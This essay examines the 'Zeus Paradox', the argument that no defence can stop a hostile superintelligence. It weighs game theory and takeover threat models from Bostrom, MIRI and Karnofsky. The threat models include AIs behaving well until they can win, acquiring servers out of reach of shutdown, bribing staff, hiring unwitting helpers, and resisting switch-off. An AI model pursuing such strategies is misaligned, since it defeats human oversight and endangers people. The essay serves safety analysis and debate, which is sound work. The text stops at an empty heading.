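# The Zeus Paradox: whether humans can plan a defence against an AI that is already superintelligent

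## What is the Zeus Paradox, and where does the term come from?

The Zeus Paradox is an argument about how people should prepare for an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves. If such an AI is hostile, and "more capable" means that it can counter anything its opponents do, then every plan of defence against it fails. On this argument, planning a defence is wasted effort, and the sensible aim is to prevent such an AI from being created. P.A. Lopez, who writes about legal rights for AI systems, named the argument, probably in the autumn of 2025. Hardly anyone else seems to use the name, but the reasoning is older and far more common.

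An early comment on the online forum LessWrong by pataphor, almost certainly Lopez's username, shows how the argument comes up in practice. AI systems run on expensive servers that people build and maintain, which seems to give people control over them. But a superintelligence could pose as a human, mine cryptocurrency, hire some people to make robot parts and others to assemble them without knowing what they were building, and then use the robots to build more servers. Somebody would presumably notice the strain on electricity grids. But a clever enough AI would get round that too, because by definition it has "found every loophole and exploited it". Each of these replies is plausible on its own, but there can always be another, because facts about grids and robots no longer decide the matter.

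### The concepts behind the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave this debate much of its vocabulary, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines it in nearly the same way, as a hypothetical agent whose intelligence far surpasses that of the most gifted human minds. Neither definition mentions winning. The Zeus Paradox depends on the stronger assumption that the AI is an unbeatable adversary, meaning an opponent that wins whatever humans do.

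Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, means an AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, have in mind AGI that also makes long-term plans and carries them out on its own. They call an AI misaligned when it pursues goals that humans do not desire, which does not require malice. Salib gives an example in the discussion under *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the LessWrong post that announced an early version of their paper. He imagines an AI whose ultimate goal is to find prime numbers. If the cheapest way to get more computing power for that were to cover the whole earth in solar panels, he writes, "we may be doomed".

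Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People call it fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years or decades. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an AGI may be able to modify its own processes and add to its own hardware in ways that no human can, and each gain makes further gains easier. The process could end with at least one system many orders of magnitude above human civilisation. Such a system might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses "AI takeover" for the danger that advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

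In the Zeus Paradox, Lopez assumes that a hostile AI is already past takeoff and has an advantage over humans, and points out that nobody can plan for a fight with it.

### How Lopez states it

Lopez states the Zeus Paradox most fully in a comment under *AI Rights for Human Safety*. He posted it after Salib and another commenter, Seth Herd, had argued over whether AIs with property rights would end up owning everything. Lopez begins by asking everyone to stop trying to counter a superintelligence, because he says that aim rests on a logical paradox. He argues that if N is anything humans do, a superintelligence is N+1, so N always falls short.

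The arithmetic is a figure of speech, but a fairly exact one. N+1 defines the opponent relative to whatever plan the defenders have, so it isn't a fixed level of ability that they could measure and then exceed. If they add a faster off switch or a second layer of guards, N goes up, but the opponent goes up by the same amount and the margin stays at one. More money and better ideas therefore don't change the result.

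Zeus is an opponent who can always turn into the perfect counterattack. Lopez complains that the discussion always ends with "But Zeus would just ___," where any power can fill the blank. He concludes that people can only act to prevent Zeus from forming. For this he proposes not a ban but a system of rights and checks and balances that would make cooperation a better bet for AIs than war. He thinks a worldwide halt will never happen.

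A reply in the thread pointed out that AIs, unlike people, can copy themselves, share memories and improve their own abilities, so checks and balances would have to catch every attempt at expansion, whether underground or in another star system. Lopez answered that an AI that had killed everyone would quickly need robots to build and maintain servers, along with raw materials, transport and protection from the weather, all while rival AIs were watching. He anticipated the retort that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence would absorb its rivals, but declined to answer it because that would be fighting Zeus again. One can imagine a superintelligence assembling molecules into demons, he wrote, but the result is "a science fiction novel with no end". He proposed using the paradox as a razor to separate the problems people can solve from everything they can imagine.

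At this point the paradox has turned from a strategic argument for focusing on prevention into a rule of debate under which people stop answering certain objections. The rule is riskier than the argument because someone has to decide which objections qualify.

Herd rejected the razor. He replied that people do have to include every imaginable thing, or a short-term solution will lead to a dead end "in which we are dead". He expects humanoid robots that could rebuild industry without human help, and he thinks it unrealistic to hope that they are more than ten years away. The two men are partly discussing different things. Lopez wants to exclude powers that an AI has only because somebody defined it that way, while Herd wants to include powers that AIs will plausibly acquire in time. Lopez offers no test for telling these apart, so the razor can exclude real problems as well as invented ones.

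The other text is a newsletter issue, the AI Rights Institute's *Play the New Interactive AI Rights Game*. Lopez wrote it after about six days of reading on the dangers of AGI, prompted by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for halting the development of superintelligence. He sees some of the dangers he read about as problems to work on, such as AIs coordinating too fast for humans to follow, sending each other signals that nobody detects, or coming to own all property. He takes a different view of extermination scenarios that begin with a superintelligence already in place, writing "so why bother" because something all-powerful can by definition do anything. He calls these scenarios the Zeus Paradox.

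"All-powerful" is a bigger claim than N+1. An N+1 opponent only has to stay one step ahead of humans, whereas an all-powerful one has no limits. Lopez switches between the two without noting the difference. His conclusion is the same either way, and he acts on it in the newsletter by planning two lists. One is of everything that could go wrong, leaving out the "Zeus-level" problems for now, and the other is of every idea that might help.

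Lopez still wants people to imagine attacks. In the LessWrong comment he calls the Zeus game great for identifying attack vectors, the routes by which an AI might do harm. In the newsletter he values Yudkowsky and Soares's book for a similar reason, because trying to list every conceivable disaster reveals failure points in a system that otherwise looks safe. His own plan provides an example. It would have AIs earn the money for their own hosting, which should limit how fast they grow. Herd had argued that energy and computing power will not constrain AIs for long, because computing keeps getting more efficient. Lopez calls this a terrifying attack vector from Zeus and takes it as a reason to keep working on the plan. But cheaper computation is an ordinary engineering trend, very unlike a demon made of molecules, and if it counts as an attack from Zeus then the category is very loose.

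The razor is also convenient for Lopez, because it dismisses the objection that most damages his own programme. He admits in the newsletter that his reading left him doubting whether a rights framework would have any value, except perhaps until AIs outgrew it. A commenter called williawa had made much the same point under pataphor's own LessWrong post, *When the AI Dam Breaks*, arguing that AIs will soon be so much more powerful than humans that they can ignore the legal system and take over. The razor's convenience doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to examine each use of it closely.

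### Dates and authorship

The dating rests on cross-references. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, written before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, gives the book's release date as 16 September 2025, and Lopez treats the book as recently published in the newsletter. The LessWrong comment that names the paradox does not mention the book, so the link between them is indirect. In other comments from the same period, pataphor discusses the book by name and predicts that it "will do wonders for waking people up".

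The argument also appears in those other comments, before it had its name. In a reply to williawa on *When the AI Dam Breaks*, pataphor describes superintelligence as "an opponent that by definition must win" and says that the idea is to prevent the all-powerful enemy from forming. *When the AI Dam Breaks* is about a report of 17 September 2025 from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, so the reply must be later than that report. The Zeus comment probably came later still, because it relies on a "Madisonian" system of checks and balances, and pataphor had thanked williawa for a link that introduced him to one such scheme.

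Pataphor is very likely Lopez, though this is an inference. In the thread with Herd, pataphor says that he launched a website for his project, opengravity.ai, the night before, and that Herd is probably the first to see it. In the AI Rights Institute newsletter, the writer announces OpenGravity.AI as his own new open-source project, and the issue ends with a notice for a forthcoming book by P.A. Lopez. Both pataphor and Lopez describe themselves as writers. *AI Legal Personhood*, by Lopez, also draws on the same material as pataphor, including the European Parliament's 2017 vote on "electronic persons" and the idea of AIs that pay their own way. The launch remark suggests that the comment came before the newsletter. The rights proposal is older than both, since the philosophy index PhilPapers added *AI Legal Personhood* (2025) on 14 September, two days before the book's release.

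In the newsletter Lopez promises another post on the paradox. If he wrote it, nobody seems to have taken it up.

### An old argument under a new name

No independent use of the name has come to light. Even Herd, replying to Lopez directly, argues with the idea and leaves the label alone. "Zeus Paradox" is therefore best read as one author's name for a widely held argument. (It is also distinct from what Lopez calls the "control paradox", the claim that tighter control of AI systems teaches them to resist more cleverly.)

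The best-known earlier version is Bostrom's. As Sotos reports in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Bostrom argued in 2014 that a superintelligence, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above beetles, would foresee and evade every human defence against it. Sotos also describes, but rejects, the inference Lopez later drew, that work on protecting other systems from misuse by a superintelligence is doomed and therefore wasted. Bostrom's argument rests on a gap in intellect, so it is a claim about the world that could turn out false for some defences. Lopez instead makes invincibility part of the definition, which means no evidence could disprove it.

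Others had reasoned from the definition of superintelligence before him. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) addresses the narrower problem of an AI that tampers with its own utility function, the formula that specifies its goals. It argues that any safeguard on that formula will fail, because a superintelligence can by definition find ways to defeat it that a human designer cannot think of.

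*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a similar argument with a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. This conclusion is more modest than Lopez's because it covers only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. The paper allows that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance. Also, someone who cannot predict an opponent's moves will not necessarily lose.

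## What does the argument prove, and what does it assume?

Lopez does not set his argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A hostile superintelligence can counter anything humans do.
2. A plan that the opponent can counter gives no protection.
3. Therefore no plan of defence gives any protection against a hostile superintelligence.
4. Work on a plan that gives no protection is wasted.
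5. Besides defending against a hostile superintelligence, all that people can do is keep one from forming.
6. Therefore the only useful work is prevention.

The conclusions follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusions must reject at least one premise. The premise about waste fails if a plan that is hopeless against a superintelligence would still stop a weaker AI, and whether it would depends on the plan. The other three premises have problems that don't depend on the particular defence.

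### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

The claim that a hostile superintelligence can counter anything is ambiguous. If "superintelligence" means an opponent that can counter anything, the claim is true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether any actual AI would be such an opponent. In the same way, knowing that a lock no one can pick will keep out every burglar doesn't help a buyer judge whether a particular lock can be picked.

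If "superintelligence" has Bostrom's meaning, the claim is that such an intellect would in fact beat every human defence. This may well be true, but his definition doesn't include winning, so it can't support the claim. That would take evidence about how well intelligence converts into power and what resources an AI and its opponents would each have. Anyone who accepts the claim as true by definition, and then applies it to AI systems that companies might build, is using "superintelligence" in two different senses.

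Tic-tac-toe shows that the two meanings differ. Humans can already play it perfectly (AI Impacts, 2022), and two perfect players always draw, so a careful ten-year-old can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Yudkowsky's definition in *Superintelligent* (2016) allows for this. It requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either far better than all humans or optimal, and he accepts that it cannot beat a human at "logical tic-tac-toe". He also says that it would presumably not be infinitely smart, all-knowing or omnipotent. So even Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic people in this debate, does not define a superintelligence as unbeatable.

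He isn't comforted by the fact that a superintelligence wouldn't be infinitely powerful, because its limits could lie far beyond anything humans can exploit. He writes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but a standard flame-retardant jumpsuit wouldn't protect someone who walked into one.

Yudkowsky does build into the idea a property he calls instrumental efficiency. If people can think of a policy that would serve the AI's goals better than the one they expect it to follow, they should stop expecting it to follow that one. This is a demanding standard, but it is much weaker than N+1. Humans won't catch the AI in a blunder they could have avoided in its place, but the AI may still have no winning move, just as a chess player with only a king left can lose without making another mistake.

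The word "superintelligence" may also fit future systems badly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, discusses Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence and "savant" AI, which is superhuman in narrow areas and far below human ability elsewhere. A savant with the wrong abilities could be a very dangerous enemy, but it would also have weaknesses that a planner could look for, and the argument from N+1 would not apply to it.

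### Who moves last

The premise that a plan gives no protection if the opponent can counter it conflates two claims. The first is that every known defence has some counter. The second is that one particular opponent will find the counter, have the resources to use it, and carry it out before the defenders change their plan.

Every defence can have an attack that beats it without any one attack beating every defence, as in rock-paper-scissors. A defender is certain to lose only if one attack does beat every defence, or if the attacker learns which defence to expect before choosing an attack. The N+1 argument assumes the attacker has this knowledge, because Zeus must know N before it can choose N+1. By the same reasoning, humans would be invincible if they could always see N+1 and answer with N+2. Lopez always gives Zeus the last move, and a player with that advantage would need little intelligence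 to win.

The game of matching pennies makes this precise. Two players each put down a penny. One wins if the coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a superintelligence is playing for a match and sees the human's coin before putting down its own. It can win every round by copying the human's coin, and so could a small child in the same position.

Now suppose that the human tosses a fair coin and keeps a hand over it until the superintelligence has committed itself. If the superintelligence plays heads with probability p, it wins with probability

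p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2,

whatever p is. It can know everything about the human's psychology and history and still win only half the time.

Yudkowsky describes a similar case in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), an essay about randomness in computing. He imagines playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who is smarter than you and knows exactly how you choose. Any method the opponent can predict will do worse than average, so your own intelligence is useless. But if you choose at random, the opponent's intelligence becomes useless too, and you win a third of the time and lose a third. *The Power of Noise*, an essay written partly in reply to Yudkowsky, observes that a player who starts losing on average can stop the losses by randomising, without working out how the opponent was winning. This matters because the usual objection to defending against a superintelligence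 is that nobody can foresee its methods.

The choice has to be truly unpredictable. Yudkowsky points out that the advantage disappears if the opponent gets a copy of the random sequence. A sequence from an ordinary computer program may also fail, because an opponent with enough computing power could try every possible starting value until one reproduced the sequence.

The algorithm in the essay's title offers some protection even without secrets. A forecaster answers a long series of yes-or-no questions using advice from n experts. She gives each expert a weight of 1, picks the answer with more total weight, and then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. Each mistake she makes removes at least a quarter of the total weight. The best expert, who is wrong m times, still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot drop below that, so she makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes.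 If there are 16 experts and the best is wrong ten times, she makes at most 33 mistakes.

This holds even if an enemy who knows her method chooses the right answers so as to hurt her as much as possible. If she instead picks at random, in proportion to the weights, her expected number of mistakes falls to at most about 19, but only if the enemy can't see the draws in advance. Either way she has a guarantee against any opponent at all. (It is a guarantee relative to her best expert, so an enemy who can make every expert wrong has nothing to fear from it.)

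We can learn less from these games about a war with an AI than we would like, because winning half the time is not enough if a single loss is fatal. If the AI needs only one win and can play ten rounds, humans survive with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Humans can improve their odds by hiding more information. An opponent who has to guess one of a million equally likely codes has a one-in-a-million chance with a single guess, which is why cryptographers care about good random numbers. But the guarantee depends on keeping the code secret and limiting the number of guesses.

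A deeper problem is that a superintelligence could choose which game the two sides play. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage the other player instead of looking for a better square. In matching pennies, it could hide a camera under the table, bribe whoever tosses the coin, or ignore the pennies and go after something the human had left unguarded. A mathematical guarantee covers only the moves the rules allow, and the world has no such rules. Yudkowsky adds in the essay on randomness that anyone facing a smarter, hostile and well-informed environment is "in a practical sense" just screwed.

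I think this rejoinder succeeds against anyone who would infer human safety from a coin toss.

But this weakens Lopez's argument, because it makes the argument depend on facts again rather than on a definition. There has to be a camera, someone has to take the bribe, and the unguarded thing has to exist. The defenders also set some of the conditions, since they build the data centres and decide what to connect to them before the AI exists. However, power grids and laboratories are exposed for years, so an AI could study them and choose when to attack. It is often reasonable to expect the attacker to have the last move, but this still has to be checked for each defence.

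### A theorem that gives humans the last move

Mehmet Ismail's *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022) proves that, under three assumptions, no superhuman AI can exist. The proof reverses the order of moves, so that the human sees the AI's strategy first.

He calls a general AI superhuman if it meets three conditions. It outperforms a human in at least one game, no human outperforms it in any game, and experts never judge its play to be below average. To outperform someone is to get a strictly higher expected payoff over a series of games in which the players swap roles, however long the series. His assumptions are these:

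- **Freedom of the Mind:** the AI cannot copy the human's brain or otherwise predict what the human will do.
- **Access:** the human can read and copy the AI's source code, and so knows its strategy at every point in the game.
- **Rationality:** the human picks whatever reply to that strategy has the highest payoff.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total payout grows each time someone continues, but a player does better by stopping just before the other one does. On the last turn, the player earns more by stopping, so the player on the turn before should stop too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, which means the first player should stop immediately. Yet in experiments with long centipede games, people overwhelmingly continue at their first chance, and they earn much more as a result.

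If the AI stops at once more than three quarters of the time, it earns less than ordinary people do, so it isn't superhuman. If it stops at once less often than that, a human who has read its code can choose the best moment to stop and earn more than the AI. By Ismail's definition, an AI that a human outperforms in even one game isn't superhuman.

Ismail (2024) counts the existence of the superhuman machine as a fourth assumption in the journal version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*. The four assumptions can't all be true, but dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. In practice, according to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), an AI may outperform the human in every game if the human is predictable, can't work out the best action, or lacks access to the machine's strategies or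 doesn't understand them.

All of those failures are likely in a real conflict. A general who could read the enemy's plans at every moment would be in the position of Zeus. Being able to read an AI's code also doesn't mean understanding it. Modern systems consist largely of numbers set by a training process, and engineers can't tell what a system will do by reading them. Rationality is a very strong assumption too, because finding the best possible reply to a strong chess program could take more calculation than any person can do, even with access to its code. The stakes in centipede are also much lower than in a real conflict, since the AI that loses only gets the smaller share of some money.

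The theorem gives no reason to expect humans to win a war against an AI. It does rule out a superintelligence that would beat its opponent in every possible game, no matter what the opponent knows. Ismail uses the theorem to recommend that governments strictly regulate digital copying of human brains and that research on superhuman AI be widely accessible, but a result about one parlour game is weak support for such broad policies.

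### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The order of moves is a weak point in Lopez's argument, but we have good reason to expect a superintelligence to win even when nobody can say how. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers cannot extrapolate past the creation of minds greater than their own.

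*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), develops this into a principle. It accepts the claim in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can foresee every decision of a mind better than their own. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't foresee its every move, but they knew it would try to win. The principle is that as an opponent gets smarter, people should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

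Arbital defends this with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and you are in more trouble than you realised, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

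Yudkowsky raises the same puzzle about human players in *Belief in Intelligence*. He knows too little chess to tell Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for both, so his belief that Kasparov is stronger must be a belief about who will win.

So people who say "But Zeus would just ___", the sentence Lopez complains about, may still be right that the AI has a way past the safeguard, even if they can't fill in the blank. Nobody can tell a defender exactly how a much stronger opponent would get past a safeguard. If Lopez's razor removes objections because they are vague, it will remove some good ones.

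The principle has conditions, however. Deep Blue's programmers could predict the result because they knew what the program was trying to do, and because skill decides a chess game when the two sides start level. Arbital makes an exception for extremely simple and sufficiently closed domains, where people may already know the best play. It takes evidence from real contests between unequal players to show how far skill makes up for a bad starting position. The principle also gives Lopez only limited support, because Arbital rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves. If they can know what such a being is trying to achieve, they can plan around its goals even when they can't predict its moves.

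### Is prevention the only thing left?

Even if every defence would fail, it wouldn't follow that people must prevent a superintelligence from existing, because they might build one that has no wish to fight them. This is an old aim in the field. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* was an early attempt to describe the design of a benevolent AI.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose, an even more extreme assumption than N+1. If it would do something terrible, he argues, its designers should treat that as a bug today, however weak the AI is. He compares it to a fault in rocket software that would blow up the engines during a rare alignment of four planets. NASA would fix the fault even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years.

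The test changes what counts as a good safeguard. Programmers who plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in power and press a pause button assume they will have time to press it. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect any new capability and pause until someone approves its use. He would also restrict it to kinds of plans that people have already allowed, instead of giving it a list of forbidden ones, so that it wouldn't try options it had suddenly gained.

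The test is based on what he calls the non-adversarial principle, that designers should never let the AI and its operators come into conflict. When designers plan an off switch, they should first work out how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and consider armed guards afterwards. An AI that is searching for a way past its guards has already gone wrong, even if it never finds one.

Lopez and Yudkowsky imagine much the same opponent, but Lopez stops planning defences, while Yudkowsky keeps them as a second line. Yudkowsky first assumes that every defensive measure will fail and asks for an AI that stays harmless anyway. He then assumes that this design has failed too, and adds measures that might work against an AI with realistic powers, such as putting its computers in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. He can do both because he asks for a design that would be safe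 even if the AI were omnipotent, without predicting that it will be.

Nobody yet knows how to build an AI that would pass. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve much once it is off, and if designers suppress this resistance in one place, it tends to come back in another. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says none of this is impossible in principle and a textbook from a hundred years in the future might contain simple ideas that work, but he thinks it is too difficult in practice for people today. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on whether AIs with alien motives could be safe, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such AIs to turn down chances at power once they are smarter than humans.

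Anyone who shares this pessimism can repair Lopez's argument by adding the premise that people won't learn to build a friendly superintelligence in time. If the other premises hold, prevention is then the only option left. But the new premise is a judgement about the state of alignment research, not a consequence of how Zeus is defined, and a good enough result could overturn it.

Lopez could reply that Zeus is hostile by definition, so making a friendly superintelligence is one way to keep Zeus from forming, and that his own scheme of rights for AIs works by giving them a reason not to fight. This is fair, but it makes "prevention" broad enough to include a worldwide ban, alignment research and legal personhood for AIs, and people who favour one of these often think another is a disaster. The claim that "only prevention is useful" becomes easy to accept because it no longer helps anyone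 choose among them.

### Is it a paradox?

Philosophers usually use "paradox" for reasoning that looks valid and starts from premises that look true, but reaches an absurd conclusion. "This sentence is false" is a paradox because it seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. The Zeus Paradox is not a paradox in this sense, because its conclusion, that nobody can beat an unbeatable opponent, is neither absurd nor surprising.

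No plan can beat an opponent who beats every plan, so the task is contradictory, and Lopez is right to tell people to stop looking for such a plan. But he is wrong to present this as a fact about superintelligence. The impossibility is a tautology that results from posing the problem badly.

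## Would a superintelligence defeat every defence?

A real superintelligence might still beat every defence, though Bostrom's definition doesn't guarantee it. People who expect it to win point to what such an AI could do, how fast it could work and how many copies could run at once.

### Which abilities would matter

Bostrom's version of the case, in *Superintelligence*, depends on what he calls cognitive superpowers, which are abilities far beyond the human level in the kinds of work that bring people power. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. The AI could do research on better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, and develop weapons that are cheap to build but able to beat human armies. It could also plan better than any human,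 and so avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop.

An AI wouldn't need all of these abilities at the start. If it were good enough at AI research, it might be able to develop the rest itself. One ability can also often substitute for another. For example, an AI that can't break into a data centre's computers may be able to pay someone who works there. So an AI's lack of hands is only weak evidence that people could stop it.

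In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that the room for improvement above the human level, which she calls "headroom", varies a great deal by task. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) She reckons that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be, so a superintelligent designer would have little to add. Weather forecasting may also have little headroom, because it is too hard for anyone to do much better.

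Grace herself guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall. She says it seems likely in contests, because a contestant only has to be better than the opponent, though she adds that the winner can't gain more than was already at stake. Hacking and military planning are contests, so the objection barely weakens those parts of Bostrom's list. It is a bigger problem for mass persuasion, where Grace imagines much better advertisements soon meeting much better resistance from the public. But an AI that wanted to take over might only have to persuade a few people once.

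### A nation of very fast scientists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a fuller case in *The Problem* (2025). It first argues that there is no reason to expect AI progress to stop at the human level. Features of the human body, such as the width of the birth canal, limit the brain, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

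MIRI then asks the reader to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of research every week. MIRI treats this as the least a superintelligence could do, since its thoughts might be better as well as faster. It expects a superintelligence to beat humanity through better technology, just as a modern army would crush an eleventh-century one.

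The figure of ten thousand is an assumption. MIRI supports it by noting that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, but a single thought may take an enormous number of switches, so faster switching doesn't necessarily mean much faster thinking. Still, existing systems already write prose and code far faster than people do, so a large speed advantage is quite likely, even if its exact size is uncertain.

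Faster thinking speeds up only part of research, as MIRI concedes. Suppose human scientists would need ten years to develop a new technology, with five spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. The fast scientists would finish the thinking in about four hours, but they would still need five years for the experiments.

MIRI replies that good thinkers find ways to need fewer experiments. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because testing is cheap, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because a failed launch is expensive. Any test would seem slow to a mind that thinks fast enough, so it would plan and simulate every project as space probe designers do. It would also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can build things and run experiments much faster than anything human-sized.

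If the fast scientists could replace nine in ten of the experiments, the five years would shrink to six months. That would put them far ahead of any human laboratory, but somebody might notice during those six months. Sotos bases his argument about defensive work on physical delays of this kind. The share of experiments the scientists could replace would vary by field. Grace describes, but does not predict, a future in which science becomes extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she gives medicine as an example of a field where it wasn't.

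In the last step of its argument, MIRI says a superintelligence wouldn't offer a fair fight. It would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could win, and it could prepare many different attempts at once, and only one would have to work. This is a real advantage for an attacker, but each attempt also adds to the risk of exposure. Each one would involve purchases, messages or accomplices that could give it away, and a failed attempt would warn people about the others.

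MIRI doubts that exposing a dangerous AI would save anyone. If a cautious company found that its AI was dangerous and halted, less careful companies could carry on, and by then economies might depend so heavily on AI that switching it off would be very costly. This is plausible, but better preparation could change how governments and companies behave, so the argument doesn't support the idea that preparation is pointless.

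### Intelligence is not the same as power

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI quotes him and adds that the real world is even worse for the defender than chess, because it allows many more kinds of move. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, insist in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on distinguishing intelligence from power. The two are easy to confuse in chess because both sides start with equal armies.

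Grace uses two imaginary people to explain why a more intelligent person can have less power. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because his society has accumulated the discoveries of millions of people and lets him buy the benefits. Most of his power comes from their intelligence and very little from his own. Within a single society, too, geniuses mostly live about as well as people of average intelligence.

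The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists alive, working on it. Grace argues that people confuse one human with a hundred thousand when they expect an AI that is a bit smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society has. An AI that wanted a modern genius's influence would also need what society gives the genius, such as money, legal rights, contacts and other people's trust. Humans might refuse to give it these.

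Grace also points out that the human side would have AI tools. When image generators appeared, an artist who used one could work almost as fast as an independent AI artist could have. If people get a tool version of each new ability, an AI's advantage over them could be much smaller than its advantage over people without AI.

This is a good objection to the picture of a lone machine that becomes slightly smarter than Einstein and takes over within a week. It is weaker against MIRI's argument, in which a whole nation of scientists already has much of humanity's written knowledge. Grace accepts that AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating with each other, which is what made Bob's society powerful. She thinks her argument leaves AIs at least as likely to come out ahead, though more slowly and less certainly.

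Her comparison with other species is weaker. She observes that intelligence varies hugely between species without the more intelligent ones taking charge, and that elephants don't rule gnats. But humans are the only species that accumulates technology, and they have wiped out many others, often without meaning to.

### Winning by numbers

If societies are powerful because they contain many people, an AI could become powerful by being copied many times. Karnofsky argues that numbers might be enough even if no single AI were smarter than a skilled human. He imagines an AI that can do anything a remote worker could do from a computer, and asks how many copies its owner could run.

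His inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that such an AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. He picks values that fit an AI arriving around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. An amount of computing equal to the training run would therefore support

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

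of work, or roughly 300 million years. The owner could spend this on about 300 million copies running for a year each. By Karnofsky's reckoning this is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the American armed forces including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

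The estimate depends on the ratio between the computation needed to train a modern AI and the vastly smaller amount needed to run it for a moment. Cotra's central figure for running a copy is ten times Karnofsky's, and substituting only that figure would cut the number of copies from 300 million to 30 million. (He notes that using all of her central figures would strengthen his point but also put the AI's arrival later.) Thirty million skilled workers who never sleep would still be a formidable opponent, so the argument can hold even if the inputs are far off.

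Karnofsky's argument has more trouble explaining how the AIs would avoid being switched off. At first, all the copies would be running on other people's servers. Karnofsky grants that if the AIs' hostility became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. In his scenario, the AIs would therefore behave well until they had property of their own where people couldn't shut them down. They could get it through human allies or by hiding what they were doing on a company's machines. He compares them to a population before a revolution, who avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to act together.

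Limiting the number of copies wouldn't remove the danger either. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares a world full of idle computers to dry tinder that a spark could ignite. A single AI that got loose and could pay for server time might multiply without anyone planning it.

His argument also requires the AIs to be hostile and to cooperate with one another. He does not try to prove this, and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that join forces against them. Hundreds of millions of copies of one system might well share a goal, but it is less clear that systems from rival companies would.

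Karnofsky makes an AI takeover easier to believe in, but the AIs he describes are far less capable than a superintelligence. AIs with human abilities would make human mistakes, and could trust the wrong accomplice or fail to think of a counter to a good plan. If their strength lay in numbers, defenders could weaken them by stopping them from renting servers or hiding on a company's machines. The copies argument is therefore a reason to fear AI well before it is superintelligent, but also to expect that some defences would work.

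### Chaos and the limits of prediction

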